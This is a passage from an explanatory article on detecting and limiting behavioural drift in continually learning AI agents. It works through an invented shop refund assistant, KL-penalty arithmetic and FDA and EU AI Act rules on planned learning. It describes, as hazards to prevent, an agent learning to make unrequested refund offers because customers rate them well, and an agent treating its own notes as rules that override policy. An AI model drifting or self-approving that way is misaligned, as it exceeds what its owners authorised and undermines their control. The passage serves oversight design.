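When measuring drift, the original is the first version that somebody approved for users. Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, but comparing them with it would mostly measure the effects of training that Cursor intended.

### Requirements that stay fixed and behaviour that may adapt

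A comparison with the original finds changes of every kind, including the wanted ones. Composer's questions show why a measured change doesn't settle the matter. Cursor wants the model to ask when a prompt is ambiguous, and objects only when it asks to avoid work. Suppose that 20% of prompts are ambiguous, and compare two invented successors to an approved version:

| Version | Asks about ambiguous prompts | Asks about clear prompts | Asks overall |
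| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Successor A | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Successor B | 80% | 10% | 24% |

Successors A and B both ask more often, by the same amount, but A has learned something useful and B has drifted. Comparing their overall rates of asking can't distinguish them. Testing them against a requirement such as "don't ask about clear prompts" can, if someone has written the requirement down and sorted the test prompts by whether they are clear.

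An operator can do much of this sorting before the agent starts to learn, by dividing its behaviour according to how freely each part may change. For the refund assistant, the division might be:

| Behaviour | How it may change | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three refund rules | Only when the owner of the refund policy changes them | An unrequested offer of $40 is drift, however well customers rate it |
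| What counts as proof of purchase | Only by additions to a written list | A bank statement counts once it is on the list |
| How often it asks for a second photo | Freely, between 2% and 20% of refund chats | A fall from 15% to 5% is wanted learning, but a fall to zero needs a review |
| Wording, and where it looks for an order number | Freely | It learns that outlet receipts carry the number on the back |

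The limits in the third row guard against a change that could be mistaken for efficiency. An assistant that never asks for a second photo may have become better at reading receipts or may have stopped checking them.

Managers had accepted bank statements eleven times before the assistant began to accept them by itself. Under the division above, the assistant's change is drift, because nobody had added bank statements to the list. The eleven decisions are a good reason to consider adding them, but they don't amount to a general rule. Each manager was judging one customer and may have relied on something else, such as a long record of honest purchases. The assistant could flag the pattern and ask the policy's owner to decide. Until then, it should keep sending such cases to a manager.

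Some changes won't fit any of the rows, because nobody can list everything an agent might learn. A safe default is to treat an unlisted change as unapproved if it affects money, permissions or a customer's rights, and to let the rest pass. This will block some useful learning, but the shop can reduce the loss by reviewing blocked changes every week and adding the good ones to the table.

### When a manager relaxes a rule

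Suppose the shop gets busy before Christmas, and the owner of its refund policy decides that, from 1 December, refunds up to $150 no longer need a manager's approval. The same action can then be drift one day and correct the next. If the assistant pays a $120 refund without approval, it breaks the policy on 30 November but follows it on 1 December.

The change should reach the specification before it reaches the assistant:

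1. The policy's owner writes down the new limit, its scope, its start date and, if it is temporary, its end date.
2. The shop saves this as a new version of the specification and keeps the old one.
3. Someone updates the known cases that the change affects.
4. An engineer changes the limit in the assistant's standing instructions and in the program that checks payments.
5. The shop runs all the known cases, including those the change shouldn't affect.

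The payment check then needs a limit that depends on the date:

allowed(p) = asked(p) and proof(p) and (amount(p) ≤ L(date of p) or approved(p))

where L is $100 until 30 November and $150 from 1 December. Otherwise, an audit in January would either excuse the November payment or condemn hundreds of proper ones in December.

Very few of the known cases change:

| Known case, with no approval in the log | Right action under the old limit | Right action under the new limit |
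| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer with a receipt asks for $90 | Pay | Pay |
| Customer with a receipt asks for $120 | Ask a manager | Pay |
| Customer with a receipt asks for $180 | Ask a manager | Ask a manager |
| Customer complains about a $120 order but asks for nothing | Offer no money | Offer no money |

The frozen copy is now wrong about the second case, but it is still a good standard for the other three. The shop should make the new baseline from this copy, changing only the limit. It can then test the current assistant against the amended copy and keep the notes that pass. Saving the current assistant as the baseline would be a serious mistake if it has also begun to offer refunds unasked, because the shop would approve those offers along with the new limit, and later comparisons would no longer show them.

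A temporary change causes another problem when it ends. By the end of January, the assistant may have written dozens of notes saying that $120 refunds need no approval, which was true at the time. If the notes remain after the limit returns to $100 on 1 February, they can lead the assistant to issue $120 refunds without the approval that the rule again requires. The shop should record which notes depend on the temporary limit, remove them on the last day and rerun the $120 case the next morning.

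#### Who may approve a change

A shift manager may have the authority to approve a $120 refund without having the authority to change the refund limit. Only the person who would have set the limit originally should be able to change it, and the specification should name that person. A larger company may want to require a second signature from someone whose results don't improve with the change, because a customer-service team judged on star ratings, for example, has a reason to favor generous refunds.

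The assistant may suggest a change but shouldn't be able to approve it, either directly or by writing a note that it treats as a rule in later chats. No one should be able to change the rules through an ordinary chat either, since a customer could claim to be the manager. The shop can prevent both by keeping the specification in a file that the assistant can read but not edit.

### Limits on how far learning can move a model

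An operator can also restrict learning in advance, so that less drift occurs. The difficulty is that most such limits slow wanted learning too.

A common method in reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for their actions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice, such as whether to offer a refund, the best solution has a simple form:

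odds of offering (new) = odds of offering (reference) × e^(Δ/β)

Here Δ is the extra reward for making the offer. Suppose the approved assistant makes unrequested offers in 2% of chats about late parcels, or odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.0204. With Δ = 1 and β = 1, training multiplies the odds by e ≈ 2.72. The rate rises to 5.3%, so the penalty limits the increase but doesn't prevent it.

The choice of reference model matters even more than the strength. If each release uses the previous one as its reference, the odds rise by a factor of 2.72 every time:

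| Release | Reference is the original | Reference is the previous release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 13.1% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 29.1% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 52.7% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 75.2% |

This is the same problem as the release gate, moved into the training. (The figures assume that the reward stays the same and that each round of training finds the best solution.)

The formula also shows the conflict between keeping old behaviour and learning new tasks. Suppose tracing a parcel before replying would earn the same extra reward as an improper, unrequested offer, and the approved assistant does it in 2% of chats. The penalty limits tracing to 5.3% of chats as well. Lowering β to 0.25 lets tracing rise to 53%, but improper offers also rise. Only a change in the reward can encourage tracing without also encouraging these offers. If the shop can detect improper offers and subtracts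 3 from the reward for each, their Δ becomes −2, and with β = 1 their rate falls to about 0.3%.

Cursor limits its training in a different way. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version on data that the same version produced, because training on an older version's data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it still improves results. This is one reason for the five-hour cycle. Shorter cycles make each step safer but also add more steps, and small losses can accumulate over them.

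The experiments described earlier give little evidence of how well such limits work. In Lim and colleagues' image classifiers, penalizing changes to important weights helped much less than well-timed resets. None of the experiments tested whether limiting learning keeps an agent within a company's rules while real customers reward it for breaking them.

The operator can also train the agent on some old cases along with the new ones. This protects the behaviour those cases cover, but testing then requires different cases.

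For an agent that learns through notes, the operator can limit what the agent learns about instead of how far it moves from the original. The harness could let the refund assistant save notes about receipt layouts, couriers and product names, and reject any note about when to pay. This would have kept out the note about early refund offers and let in the one about outlet receipts. The filter will make mistakes. For example, it might accept "customers with late parcels were happy with $40" because that reads like a fact about customers. But it applies the shop's own distinction between wanted and unwanted learning, which a limit on distance can't do.

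### How regulators treat planned learning

Regulators face this problem when a manufacturer wants to keep improving a product after approval. The United States and the European Union both ask the manufacturer to describe the learning in advance.

#### Medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer that makes certain changes to a medical device normally has to send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a new submission. A 2022 law gave the agency explicit authority to accept planned changes in advance, as RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* explains. The manufacturer describes them in a predetermined change control plan, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued in August 2025, recommends three parts. The refund assistant isn't a medical device, but its owner could write a plan along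 the same lines:

| Part of the plan | Refund assistant |
| --- | --- |
| The planned changes | Learn new receipt layouts |
| How the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them | Save notes on that subject only, run the known cases on the new version and the original, and release if no category loses more than 1 point |
| An assessment of their impact | A wrongly learned layout could let forged receipts through |

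The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says the manufacturer can then make changes exactly as the plan prescribes without a new submission, but needs one for any deviation. Ballard Spahr, their law firm, adds that the plan should assess the risks of the changes "individually and cumulatively". Assessing cumulative risk matters when updates are frequent, because 34 changes can each be harmless and still add up to a large loss.

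#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain regulated products. A shop's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk. Two provisions deal directly with high-risk systems that keep learning, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their text as amended in July 2026.

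Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The refund assistant's learning from star ratings is broadly this kind of loop.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification", which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Learned changes don't count if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* in the Act's preamble, as published by the European Commission, clarifies that the provider must also have assessed them at that time. A provider therefore can't excuse drift by declaring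 afterwards that the system was meant to learn.

The answer depends largely on how broadly the provider describes the planned learning. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, interprets the exemption as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment. It also notes that providers can choose strategically how wide to make that assessment. A plan that merely allowed the refund assistant to "learn from customer feedback" would cover even the worst note in its memory store, so a useful plan has to set limits that can be tested.

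Some of CERRE's examples show how hard it is to tell drift from wanted learning. An employer routinely retrains a hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, but its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In a hospital, one system estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient. The supplier of the first system improves it as its plan allows. The second may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because the scores it receives no longer mean quite the same thing. Testing each system against its own original version might not reveal this, so the hospital would need to test them together.

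General-purpose agents are harder still to judge, because they usually have no initial assessment to compare with. CERRE concludes that the Act's rule on changes of purpose doesn't suit an agent that takes up a high-risk task no operator assigned it very well. As of June 2026, the European Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification.

The obligations also start later than the EU first planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the sections that contain Article 15 until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 43 isn't in the postponed sections, but it will have little practical effect before those dates, because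 its assessment checks the postponed requirements and the provider's duty to undergo it is also postponed.

The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amended text doesn't explain whether a system can change its own design by learning. If it can't, a hiring agent that a company puts into use in November 2027 could keep learning for years without having to meet the requirements that would have applied if the company had put it into use a month later.
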